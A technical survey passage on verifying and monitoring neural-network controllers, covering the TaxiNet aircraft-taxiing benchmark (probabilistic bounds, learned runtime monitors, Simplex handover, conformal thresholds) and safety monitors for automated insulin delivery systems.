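In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues address part of this problem by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The researchers built one Markov chain for each kind of light and joined stretches of 20 steps. The table shows the maximum probability of an error (the aircraft exceeding the offset or heading limit), given at least a 90% chance that the aircraft starts in the stated position.

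| Light in the two stretches | Starts at the centre, pointing straight | Starts far to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One chain from all images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The older approach, shown in the last row, gives an estimate that is ten times too high for a well-placed aircraft in good light and much too low in the dark. An operator who saw only the pooled figure would not know that most of the risk comes from taxiing in the dark.

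Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk when nobody knows how the light will change. They look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position that, if true before a stretch, is also true after it, whatever the light. If the error probability of each stretch is then at most ε, the probability over k stretches is at most

```
1 − (1 − ε)^k
```

They proved this with ε = 0.306 for bright and dark stretches in any order. After four stretches the bound is already 77%, so it is valid but of little practical use. They also advise against taking the probabilities too literally because the models are coarse; the taxiing model has just 15 combinations of offset and heading.

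### Why 381 runs

Another option is to keep the simulator's own images and give up on covering every case. In *SAVER*, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) tested the small taxiing network this way. The aircraft started 5 m from the centreline with a heading error of 10°, and they added random noise to every pixel. They wanted at least a 90% chance that the aircraft would be within 1 m of the centreline after 100 m.

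To choose the number of runs, they used the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Suppose we record where n independent runs end. For any distance, we can compare the share of recorded runs that ended within it with the true probability. The inequality limits the chance that these differ by more than ε for any distance at all:

```
P(largest difference > ε) ≤ 2·e^(−2·n·ε²)
```

If we want this chance to be at most β, we set the right-hand side to β and solve for n:

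```
n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2·ε²)
```

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this is ln(2000) / 0.02 = 7.601 / 0.02 = 380.05, so 381 runs are enough. They took two hours. The number of runs does not depend on the size of the network or the image. Lowering β to one in a million for more confidence raises it only to 726, but lowering ε to 0.01 for more precision, with β still at 0.001, raises it to 38,005.

The inequality holds for all distances at once, so an engineer can choose the limit after looking at the results. If the engineer fixes the limit beforehand and every run satisfies it, 66 runs are enough for 99.9% confidence that the true probability of satisfying it is at least 90%.

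Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues could not confirm the 1 m requirement. Based on the 381 runs, the limit would have to increase to 1.9 m. A second method, which needs only 126 runs and uses the worst of them, gave a limit of 2.25 m. If the 90% matters, 2.25 m is the limit to use, because 1.9 m is the distance within which 90% of the recorded runs ended, and with an error of up to 0.1 the true probability could be as low as 80%. For the same reason, 381 runs can confirm a 90% requirement only if all of them satisfy it, and can refute it only if fewer than 80% do.

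This result applies to one starting position, one kind of noise and one point on the runway. It does not contradict the proofs with the generated runway, because those proofs did not include pixel noise or guarantee that the aircraft would come within 1 m.

None of these studies checked Boeing's original formula, which requires the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m. They used limits of 10 m, 8 m and 1 m, and the 1 m limit applied only at the end of the run. The researchers studied the same aircraft and task, but each group wrote a requirement that suited its method. TaxiNet is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that one formula can serve for both testing and proof.

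### World models with physical inputs

A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which conditions a range of them covers. Katz and colleagues trained their GAN on latent values from −1 to 1 but restricted the proof to values from −0.8 to 0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of that range. The proof may fail on images that no camera would take if the range is too wide, and it leaves out real images if the range is too narrow.

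Recent work uses world models, networks that learn to generate what a sensor would record in a given environment. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) drops the latent variables, so each state produces exactly one image. This makes the reachable sets much tighter but removes all variation in light and weather.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the variation but ties it to physical quantities. In its model of a road, the latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. A proof over the full range therefore covers conditions that an engineer can name.

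They have not yet verified the taxiing system with a world model. On that task they measured only image quality, and their model reproduced unseen runway images with about a fifth less error than a GAN of the same size. The proofs concern a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues divided its possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tested their verification procedure with two stand-in cameras:

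| Stand-in camera | Verification by | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Nearly all of the undecided cells in the last row are ones the researchers had not yet analysed. The complete result for the GAN took 1,043 hours on graphics processors, even though the images are only 32 × 32 pixels. For the colour images, the researchers also replaced the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify. The original type of network estimates distances more than twice as accurately, so for now an engineer has to choose between the more accurate network and the one with the proof.

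### Does a proof about a stand-in camera apply to a real one?

The main objection to all the stand-ins is that a real camera may produce images that they cannot. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with a generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, and they present the method as a supplement to simulation and testing. How much it adds depends on how closely the stand-in matches the camera, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure this.

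For each training image, Katz and colleagues computed the closest image that the generator could produce for the same aircraft position, over all permitted latent values. This test can expose a generator that leaves out features of the training images. One of their candidates produced only views from between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof with it would have covered a runway on which the camera never sees a dash. The test showed that this generator was worse, and they used another.

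Akinwande and colleagues' comparison of image quality is less relevant to a proof. They set the GAN's latent variables to the middle of their range and compared the resulting image with the real one. This measures how good a typical image is, whereas a proof needs the full range of generated images to include the real ones.

Generated images may also not need to match real ones pixel for pixel. Geng and colleagues train their world model so that the controller reacts to a generated image as it would to the real one, and they give more weight to the pixels that affect its action. This is closer to what matters for safety, but they minimise the average difference in the controller's action, while a proof about the real system would need a limit on the largest difference. An engineer could then add that limit to the analysis as a disturbance.

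A more basic problem is that all these tests use images from the same source as the training data. Katz and colleagues took their images from a 200 m stretch that begins about 300 m down the runway, and left other weather and times of day to future work. A generator could match all of those images perfectly and still produce no images of the dim mornings, afternoon shadows or runway crossings that caused Fremont and colleagues' version of TaxiNet to fail.

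Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their world model only on simulated images, and they state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces. They cite evidence that failures found in world models also occur in real systems. This supports using the models to search for failures, because an engineer can replay a suspected crash in the original simulator or on a test track. No single replay can confirm a proof, and the proof no longer applies once the camera records an image the generator cannot produce.

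## Monitoring the taxiing network and handing over control in time

The best retrained version of TaxiNet still violated its formula in 14% of Fremont and colleagues' simulated runs, and no proof covers everything its camera might record. Engineers can reduce the remaining risk with a monitor that tracks the aircraft in operation and switches to a more trustworthy controller before a failure.

### A known requirement and unknown safe conditions

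Boeing's formula requires the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. An alarm raised when the formula's robustness value turns negative comes too late to prevent a violation, because the aircraft has already crossed that limit. The monitor also needs the aircraft's true offset from the centreline to compute the value, and TaxiNet may estimate that offset wrongly.

An alternative is to monitor the network's operating conditions. The car industry uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which an automated system is meant to operate safely. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), the European aviation regulator EASA also applies the term to individual machine-learning components. The same paper notes that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify this domain. The requirement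 on the aircraft's offset is a single line, but engineers could not infer from it that TaxiNet fails on clear afternoons. Fremont and colleagues discovered those failures only by simulating thousands of runs.

### Learning a monitor from labelled runs

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, use such simulations to learn the monitor automatically. The formula supplies the labels:

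1. Simulate many runs in varied environments and record everything.
2. Keep only signals that the aircraft can observe and trust in operation. For TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues suggest using the weather and the time of day but not the camera images or the network's output.
3. Cut each run into short windows, so that the monitor reacts to recent events and not to how the run began.
4. Label each window by looking ahead in the same run. If the formula fails within a set number of steps, the prediction horizon, the label is "alarm".
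5. Resolve contradictions. Two identical windows can have different futures, because the remaining signals leave out part of the situation. A cautious engineer labels both "alarm", and a less cautious one averages their robustness values.
6. Train a classifier to predict the label from the window.

Suppose the offset is 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.6 m at five successive steps, each window covers two steps, and the horizon is three steps. The first window ends when the offset is 0.6 m, but its label is "alarm" because the offset exceeds 1.5 m three steps later.

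A monitor that matches every label exactly is hard to learn because the simulation data are noisy and there are many possible inputs. Even a coarse division of the taxiing signals into 16 times of day, six cloud types, four levels of rain, eight starting positions and whether there are skid marks gives 6,144 combinations at each step. Torfah and colleagues instead learned decision trees, which are sequences of simple questions that an engineer can read. They weighted missed failures more heavily than false alarms during learning.

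A 2022 successor to the method defines the operational design domain more strictly. A window belongs to the domain only if every run that could have produced it satisfies the formula for the whole prediction horizon. The successor also tests the monitor in simulation, adds its false alarms and misses to the training data, and retrains the monitor. In the bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) tried a variation of this method on a simulated car approaching a parked one. The decision trees prevented nearly all collisions in simple scenarios but raised far too many alarms in more complex ones.

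### What the taxiing monitors learned

For TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues required the aircraft to get within 2.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. They labelled data from 500 simulations and, to ignore brief violations, counted a moment as safe if the formula held in at least eight of the ten steps after a five-step horizon.

One decision tree received only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It raised alarms mainly in clear weather between noon and 6 pm, the conditions in which the aircraft's shadow had confused the network. It raised far fewer under heavy cloud.

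With this monitor, the aircraft still left the runway in many runs near the 1,000 ft markers, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. Torfah and colleagues therefore trained another tree on ten-step windows that included the skid marks. After ten steps on skid marks, the new tree raised an alarm, and a simple program that imitated a human pilot steered the aircraft back to the centre. TaxiNet resumed control once the skid marks ended.

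Fremont and colleagues had found that tyre marks made almost no difference to their version of TaxiNet. The two networks were presumably trained on different images. An operational design domain is therefore specific to one trained network, and engineers have to learn the monitor again whenever they retrain the network. If the new network has learned to handle shadows, a monitor that still flags clear afternoons would only cause false alarms.

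Torfah and colleagues illustrate the improvement with example runs, which show that the method can work. They do not report how often their monitors missed a failure or raised a false alarm, so the runs do not show how reliable the method is.

### Simplex and the condition for a safe handover

This arrangement of controllers is called the Simplex architecture, which engineers already use in avionics. It has four parts: a learned controller that normally steers, a simpler, verified fallback controller, a monitor, and a rule for when to switch between the controllers in either direction. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies Simplex to the taxiing problem with several different monitors. Its fallback slows or stops the aircraft when a monitor predicts a large deviation from the centreline.

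A good fallback controller and an accurate monitor are not enough to make the system safe. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback controller, acting alone, satisfies the requirement. The switching rule must then guarantee the following:

```
The learned controller may stay in charge in state x only if
every state the system can reach before the fallback takes effect is in R.
```

The stop-sign rule from Fulton and colleagues is a condition of this type, with full braking as the fallback. They could prove the rule because they had a formula for R and assumed the distance to the sign was correct. A learned monitor has neither, so it can only approximate the rule.

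Some states lie outside R regardless of the monitor. Chakraborty and colleagues found that an aircraft too close to the runway edge lacks the control authority to turn back, especially when it points outwards. An alarm in such a state counts as a correct detection but may not save the aircraft.

R also depends on the requirement. A fallback that stops the aircraft 4 m from the centreline keeps it on the runway, but violates the formula that requires the aircraft to get within 2.5 m of it and stay there. To satisfy that formula, the fallback must be able to steer without TaxiNet, as a human pilot can.

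### How far ahead the monitor must look

The prediction horizon depends on the fallback, as a simple example shows. An aircraft rolls at v = 5 m/s with its nose 10° off the runway's direction, so it drifts sideways at about 0.87 m/s. The runway edge is 10 m from the centreline. After an alarm, the fallback takes r = 2 s to react and then brakes at b = 1 m/s² without changing the heading.

The aircraft rolls v·r = 10 m during the reaction time and v²/(2·b) = 12.5 m while braking. Without an alarm, it would cover those 22.5 m in 4.5 s, so the alarm must come at least 4.5 s before the aircraft would reach the edge:

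```
horizon ≥ r + v/(2·b) = 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 s
```

| Prediction horizon | Offset when the alarm comes | Offset when the aircraft stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 7.4 m | 11.3 m (off the runway) |
| 4.5 s | 6.1 m | 10.0 m (at the edge) |
| 6 s | 4.8 m | 8.7 m |
| 10 s | 1.3 m | 5.2 m |

A ten-second horizon leaves plenty of room, but it raises an alarm when the aircraft is only 1.3 m from the centreline. A working TaxiNet would usually correct the heading in time from there, so most of these alarms would be false.

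If the monitor makes one decision a second and is wrong in 1% of safe seconds, a ten-minute taxi produces about six false alarms. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove nearly all of them if the errors were independent, but they probably are not, because a shadow or a skid mark can cause errors for many seconds. The requirement also delays a real alarm by two seconds, so the horizon must grow from 4.5 s to 6.5 s, and predictions further ahead are usually less accurate.

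Even a monitor that never misses a failure within its horizon can raise the alarm too late. Cluitmans gives the example of a car that brakes at the alarm and still hits the obstacle. The alarm was correct, so a count of missed failures would not include the crash. Engineers therefore also need to measure how often the whole system violates its formula with the monitor and fallback switched on.

### A monitor that reads the camera image

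Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, made that measurement for taxiing. Unlike Torfah and colleagues, they let the monitor use the camera image. They used reachability analysis on simulator samples to estimate the states from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway within eight seconds. They then trained an image classifier on 240,000 pictures from three runways, each labelled by whether the aircraft's state was in this set.

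They tested the classifier at a time of day missing from its training data, on the same three runways and two new ones. It flagged 90–97% of the images that led to a failure. They did not report false-alarm rates, but a minimum can be calculated for one set of tests at San Francisco. There, the classifier was right on 90.3% of the dangerous images but only 89.7% of all images, so it must have been right on less than 89.7% of the safe images and raised a false alarm on more than one in ten of them.

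A more common approach is to train several copies of a network and raise an alarm when they disagree. Gupta and colleagues tried this with five copies of TaxiNet. All five agreed on a wrong answer in some dangerous states, and they disagreed in some safe states near the centreline.

Their fallback reduces the speed by 0.01 m/s for every flagged image, at 25 images a second. An isolated false alarm therefore does little harm, but a full stop from 5 m/s takes 500 consecutive flagged images, or 20 s and 50 m. The formula above gives a minimum horizon of ten seconds for this fallback, even with no reaction time, but the labels used a horizon of only eight seconds. On a fixed heading, an aircraft first flagged eight seconds from the edge would cross it at about 2.2 m/s. Steering can improve on this, because a slower aircraft turns more tightly at the same turn rate.

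On one test runway, the monitor and fallback reduced the share of starting states that led off the runway from 25.75% to 18.24%. About 70% of the failures remained, although the classifier recognised more than 90% of dangerous images. Chakraborty and colleagues later reported a reduction to 14.83%. They used a ten-second horizon but also changed how they computed the labels and set the alarm threshold, so the horizon may not explain the improvement.

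### Predictions with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way to choose an alarm threshold with a guaranteed error rate, and it works with any predictor, however inaccurate. Suppose a program observes the beginning of a run and computes a prediction ρ̂ of ρ, the actual robustness value of the whole run for an STL formula.

1. Collect n new runs that played no part in training, and compute the error ρ̂ − ρ for each. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
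2. Sort the errors and let C be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)·(1 − α) rounded up and α is the accepted error rate.
3. In operation, raise an alarm whenever ρ̂ − C is below zero.

If the new run comes from the same distribution as the n calibration runs, then

```
P( ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C ) ≥ 1 − α
```

This holds because the new run's error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1). With 99 runs and α = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.4 m, a predicted margin of 0.6 m means the true margin is at least 0.2 m with 95% probability. A predicted margin of 0.3 m triggers an alarm.

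This guarantee ensures only that at most 5% of all runs end in a violation without an alarm. If 4% of runs violate the formula, a monitor that never raises an alarm also meets that limit. The guarantee also covers only one prediction per run. To get the same guarantee for 20 predictions together, an engineer can allow each an error rate of 0.25%, but then needs at least 399 calibration runs.

Chakraborty and colleagues avoid the problem of rare violations by calibrating only on images that lead to a failure. Their classifier gives each image a danger score, and they set the threshold so that the classifier flags a new dangerous image with probability at least 1 − α. With 199 calibration images and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 190th highest score. The method does not limit false alarms. It also treats images one at a time, so it does not give the probability that the aircraft completes a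 whole run safely.

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration data and the new case come from the same distribution and their order does not matter. A new airport can break this assumption. Gupta and colleagues tested their monitor on a runway with yellow lines, which the training runways did not have. The lines confused TaxiNet, and the monitor often failed to raise an alarm. If no event's probability changes by more than ε between calibration and operation, the guarantee falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − ε at worst. But nobody can measure ε for a runway the aircraft has not yet visited. Switching on the fallback also changes which states the aircraft visits, so runs recorded without it are not strictly the right calibration data.

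Conformal prediction also cannot make a poor predictor useful. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors on problems that included an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway. A conformal monitor did badly, and they attribute this to it being designed for systems without random behaviour. Their own monitor learns a range for each transition probability and assumes the riskiest values in those ranges. The ranges stay wide for rarely visited states, so the monitor errs towards raising alarms where it has little data.

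On the smaller problems, it nearly always missed fewer violations than an ideal monitor, which makes the best possible risk estimate from noisy observations. It raised only slightly more false alarms. On a landing problem with 10,760 states, all the learned monitors were far from the ideal, and a version with twice as many states did not finish within 12 hours.

### Formulas over image embeddings

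An STL monitor for a camera-based system usually needs another program to turn images into quantities such as an offset. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, remove that step. A pretrained vision network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. In Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), the engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and the basic statement is that the current image resembles them:

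```
smallest distance from the current embedding to a reference embedding ≤ ε
```

ETL combines these statements with "not", "and", "until", "always" and "eventually", as in LTL. It has robustness values but no time intervals, so a deadline would need an extra counter. In one example, the reference images show a robot gripper that is not holding an object, the distance threshold ε is 0.409, and the formula requires the gripper to stay empty. The distances for four successive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin shrinks from 0.082 to about −0.02, and the formula fails at the fourth image, in which the gripper has grasped the object.

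Kapoor and colleagues choose ε from labelled examples. One option maximises the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of real events detected. The other uses conformal prediction to guarantee a chosen level of recall. They compared the results with the true states in three settings:

| Setting | ETL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car reaching or avoiding places | F1 0.80–0.85 | none |
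| Simulated robot arms, average of three tasks | F1 0.817 | 0.790 and 0.751 for two other embedding monitors |
| Recordings of real robot arms, five episodes | F1 0.813 | 0.390 for a vision-language model |

The average for simulated arms covers a wide range, from 0.593 for sorting blocks to 0.961 for picking up and placing an object. In the real recordings, ETL identified the correct order of events in four of five episodes. The vision-language model in that comparison was a small one from 2024, so current models might do much better.

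For the simulated car reaching a goal, the looser conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. Whether that is safer depends on the formula. If the reference images show a danger zone, the monitor misses fewer dangers. If they show a goal or a safe state, the monitor is more likely to report success falsely. An engineer therefore has to decide for each statement in a formula whether a looser or a stricter threshold is more cautious.

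Kapoor and colleagues did not test ETL on taxiing. Their monitor reports a violation only after it has occurred, so a timely handover would need reference images of an earlier warning state, such as an aircraft drifting towards the edge. The embeddings would also have to distinguish offsets of 1 m and 2 m while changing little with shadows and clouds. ETL works poorly when different situations have similar embeddings, which probably caused its one error in the order of events.

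## Insulin delivery and monitors whose thresholds are learned from data

Torfah and colleagues learned their taxiing monitors entirely from labelled runs. Researchers working on insulin pumps have tried monitors in which people write the form of each rule and the thresholds are learned from data.

People with type 1 diabetes no longer produce insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. In an automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, a sensor typically measures glucose every five minutes, an algorithm calculates an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. The aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Many systems still rely on the patient to request an extra dose before a meal.

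Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (glucose below 70 mg/dL), which can lead to coma or death. Too little causes hyperglycaemia (above 180), which damages the eyes, kidneys and heart over time and can become an emergency above 300. An overdose is harder to correct. *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) reports that commercial systems could not deliver glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose, so a patient with too much insulin had to eat or drink sugar. Insulin starts to act after about 20 minutes, peaks at around 90 and lasts four to six hours, so a controller has to keep track of insulin on board, the part of earlier doses that is still active.

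The safe amount of insulin on board varies by patient. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) injected controller faults into simulations of ten patients. The share of faults that led to a hazard ranged from 6.7% for one patient to 92.4% for another. A single limit would miss overdoses in some patients or cause needless alarms in others.

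### From two hazards to twelve templates

Zhou and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before the pump carries it out. They derived its rules from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm. Their analysis draws on an accident model called STAMP, which treats safety as a control problem. In this view, a command is dangerous only in certain contexts. Extra insulin is usually right at 250 mg/dL and could be fatal at 60. The analysis goes as follows:

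1. List the accidents and hazards with the help of clinicians. Here, the hazards are too much insulin and too little.
2. Choose the quantities that matter: glucose, insulin on board, and whether each is rising or falling.
3. Combine every context with every command. The commands are to increase, decrease, keep or stop insulin.
4. Mark the combinations that could lead to a hazard.

Each marked combination becomes an STL formula of the form "in this context, never issue this command". One of them is

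```
G ( glucose < target and glucose falling
    and IOB rising and IOB > β   →   not "increase insulin" )
```

where IOB is insulin on board and β is a threshold that the analysis leaves open. There are 12 such templates, each with its own threshold. Eleven forbid a command, and one requires the pump to stop when glucose is below a certain level. An engineer or a doctor can read them and argue about them before anybody has chosen a number. (Other methods infer the whole formula from data.)

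Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor depends on a complete list of templates, and the published list has a gap. Its templates forbid increasing insulin only when glucose is below target and falling. A controller that keeps adding insulin at 200 mg/dL therefore violates none of them, however much insulin is still active from earlier doses. The monitor raises an alarm only after glucose has fallen below target, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

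### Fitting a threshold to one patient

To find the thresholds, Zhou and colleagues simulated each patient with faults in the controller and collected the runs that ended in a hazard. For the template above, the margin of such a run is

```
r = IOB − β
```

measured when the controller issued the dangerous command. If r is negative, the template does not cover the command and the monitor misses it. If r is large, β is far too low and the monitor also raises alarms in harmless situations. The best threshold is therefore tight, with r close to zero, but never on the wrong side.

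Squared error is a poor guide to this because it treats both sides alike. A margin of −0.5 costs 0.25, and so does a margin of +0.5. Zhou and colleagues use a lopsided loss instead:

```
loss(r) = e^(−r) + r − 1 / (1 + e^(−2r))
```

A margin of −0.5 now costs 0.88 and a margin of +0.5 only 0.38, which is about the lowest value the function takes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that in three faulty runs the controller increased insulin with 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0 units on board, and all three ended in hypoglycaemia. Minimising squared error would set β to the average, 2.33 units, and the monitor would miss the first two runs. The lopsided loss has its minimum at about 1.78 units, just below the lowest value, so the monitor would catch all three. If the values were more widely scattered, even this loss could set β too high to catch some runs, so Zhou and colleagues also require r ≥ 0 for every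 hazardous run.

Suppose this patient's target is 120 mg/dL. One night glucose is 105 and falling, insulin on board is 2.0 units and rising, and the controller commands more insulin. With β = 1.78, the command violates the template, and the monitor replaces it with a dose of zero. With β = 2.33, the pump would deliver the commanded insulin.

### Results on simulated patients

Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor with two controllers, each on a different simulator. They ran OpenAPS, an open-source controller, on Glucosym, which models ten real patients. They ran a simpler basal-bolus controller on ten virtual patients from the UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for preclinical testing. They simulated each of the 20 patients in 882 runs of about 12 hours, with one fault per run. A fault might freeze a glucose reading inside the controller or force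 the insulin rate to its maximum.

The researchers used a separate index of glucose risk, rather than the monitor's own rules, to determine which runs were hazardous. They used the same data to test monitors based on medical guidelines, on a physiological model that predicts the next glucose value, and on machine learning alone. In the table, a dash means they did not report a mitigation test.

| Monitor | F1, Glucosym | F1, UVA-Padova | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
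|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 | – | – |
| Physiological model | 0.73 | 0.96 | 4.3% | 123 |
| Decision tree | 0.81 | 0.62 | 40.3% | 227 |
| Simple neural network | 0.86 | 0.67 | 39.0% | 177 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.88 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Templates, thresholds not fitted | 0.84 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Templates, thresholds fitted | 0.97 | 0.98 | 54.0% | 8 |

The paper's headline figure is an increase in F1 of "up to 1.4 times", meaning a 141% increase, from 0.41 to 0.98. The lower score came from a guideline monitor that raised an alarm at 99% of the safe moments on that simulator. Compared with the best alternative on each simulator, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 on one and from 0.96 to 0.98 on the other.

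The F1 scores also count individual readings. When Zhou and colleagues evaluated whole runs, the fitted monitor's false-alarm rate was 10–12%, compared with about 1% or less for single readings. The decision tree still did much worse, raising a false alarm in more than half of the harmless runs on one simulator and nearly all of them on the other.

Mitigation depends heavily on timing. The fitted monitor raised its alarm about two hours before the hazard on average, at least 1.6 hours earlier than the monitor with the physiological model, but it prevented only 54% of hazards. Zhou and colleagues used a crude response that gave zero insulin for a predicted overdose and a fixed maximum dose for a predicted underdose. They also note that a system with only an insulin pump has limited means of recovery. The gap in the templates may also have contributed to the low prevention rate.

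For three patients, Zhou and colleagues compared thresholds fitted to the individual with thresholds learned from other patients. The individual thresholds missed at most 2% of hazards, while the shared ones missed 21–28%. The fitted templates also generalized better to unfamiliar data than purely learned monitors did. On runs without injected faults, the templates' F1 score fell by 3.9%, while the learned monitors' scores fell by at least 48.9%.

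This is hard to use on real patients because fitting the thresholds requires runs in which the pump gives dangerous doses. Nobody can ethically collect those from a person, so the thresholds are only as good as the simulation of that person. The simulated patients also never ate or exercised, so these templates could classify a correct dose just before a meal as an overdose if glucose was low and falling.

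### KnowSafe chooses the correction as well

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) is a later system that addresses the weak response. It uses one neural network to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead and another to forecast two hours ahead. If a forecast leaves the range of 70–180 mg/dL, a path planner from robotics searches for a gradual route back to the target, and a third network converts the route into doses. The planner rejects routes on which glucose would fall by more than 5 mg/dL or rise by more than 3 mg/dL in five minutes.

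The STL rules here state what the pump should do, for example "increase insulin within a set time of entering this context". They act as a penalty during training when the network's doses disagree with them. The researchers reran 6,545 simulations that had ended in a hazard, using KnowSafe and several alternatives:

| How the system predicts hazards | How it chooses doses | Hazards prevented |
|---|---|---|
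| Networks trained with domain knowledge | Planner and network with domain knowledge (KnowSafe) | 92.8% |
| The same networks | A single network with domain knowledge | 88.5% |
| A network without domain knowledge, compared with the controller | The same network | 85.4% |
| Networks without domain knowledge | Planner and network without domain knowledge | 52.7% |
| Fixed rules | Fixed rules | 50.9% |

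Domain knowledge accounts for a difference of 40 percentage points between KnowSafe and the same design without it. That knowledge includes both the STL rules and limits on how fast glucose can change, so the experiment does not show how much the STL rules contributed. The system in the third row did well without domain knowledge, but it intervened in 96.9% of harmless runs and caused a hazard in 21.3% of them. KnowSafe intervened in 5.4% of harmless runs and caused no hazards in them.

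The 50.9% for fixed rules is a fairer comparison for the 92.8% than the earlier monitor's 54%, which comes from a study that defines a hazard differently. The researchers tested only the glucose forecasts on patient data, because testing the corrections on patients would have endangered them.

### Sensor errors in a controller on clinical trial

Both monitors rely on accurate glucose readings. KnowSafe still prevented 88.7% of hazards under simulated sensor attacks, but only with an additional detector and a method for reconstructing the missing readings. An earlier study suggests that ordinary sensor error deserves more attention. *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System* (Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) searched for failures in an overnight controller, then in phase II clinical trials, by running its actual code with a simulated patient. The controller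 was conventional, with about 900 lines of code that predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead and applied rules to the prediction.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested an insulin controller against ten narrow temporal-logic properties rather than requiring glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL at all times, because an unexpected meal or dose by the patient can always break that requirement. The falsification tool S-TaLiRo varied 127 inputs, of which 120 were errors in successive sensor readings, and found violations of eight properties. In one run, the pump resumed insulin while glucose was below 70. In another, it shut off for five minutes while glucose was about 400. The controller also caused hypoglycaemia in a simulated patient whose glucose would have stayed above 80 without it.

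Sensor error seemed to be the main cause of the failures. Because the monitor in Zhou and colleagues' design reads the same sensor as the controller, such errors could mislead both at once. But S-TaLiRo could assign each reading any error of up to 20 mg/dL, and real sensors may never produce some of those sequences of errors. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggested retuning the prediction and requiring glucose to pass a minimum level before insulin resumes, but they did not know how likely the failures were and wanted to estimate this before anyone changed the controller.

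*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) avoids the unusable requirement in another way, by adding an operator that counts the total time for which a condition holds. An engineer can then require glucose to be below 70 for less than 4% of a day (about 58 minutes) and within range for at least 70%. The paper reports monitoring these requirements on 100 simulated traces.

### Neural networks in the dosing algorithm

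Zhou and colleagues tested both monitors with conventional dosing algorithms, so only the monitors involved learning. A monitor that reads only sensor values and commands could also supervise a learned controller, but they did not test this.

In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan (2018) use neural networks inside the controller to model the patient. From three hours of glucose and insulin data, one network predicts average glucose 30 minutes ahead, and others predict upper and lower bounds that actual glucose should rarely cross. An optimiser looks for doses that bring the predicted average close to 140 mg/dL while keeping both bounds within safe limits. If it finds none, it relaxes some of the limits, and if that fails too, the pump returns to the patient's usual background rate or stops.

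This controller kept glucose in range 93% of the time on virtual patients from a physiological simulator, and 69% of the time on patient models learned from clinical data. In the test based on clinical data, the simulated patient was a second network trained on the same data as the controller's own network. This may have made the task easier, although the researchers think it may also have added noise.

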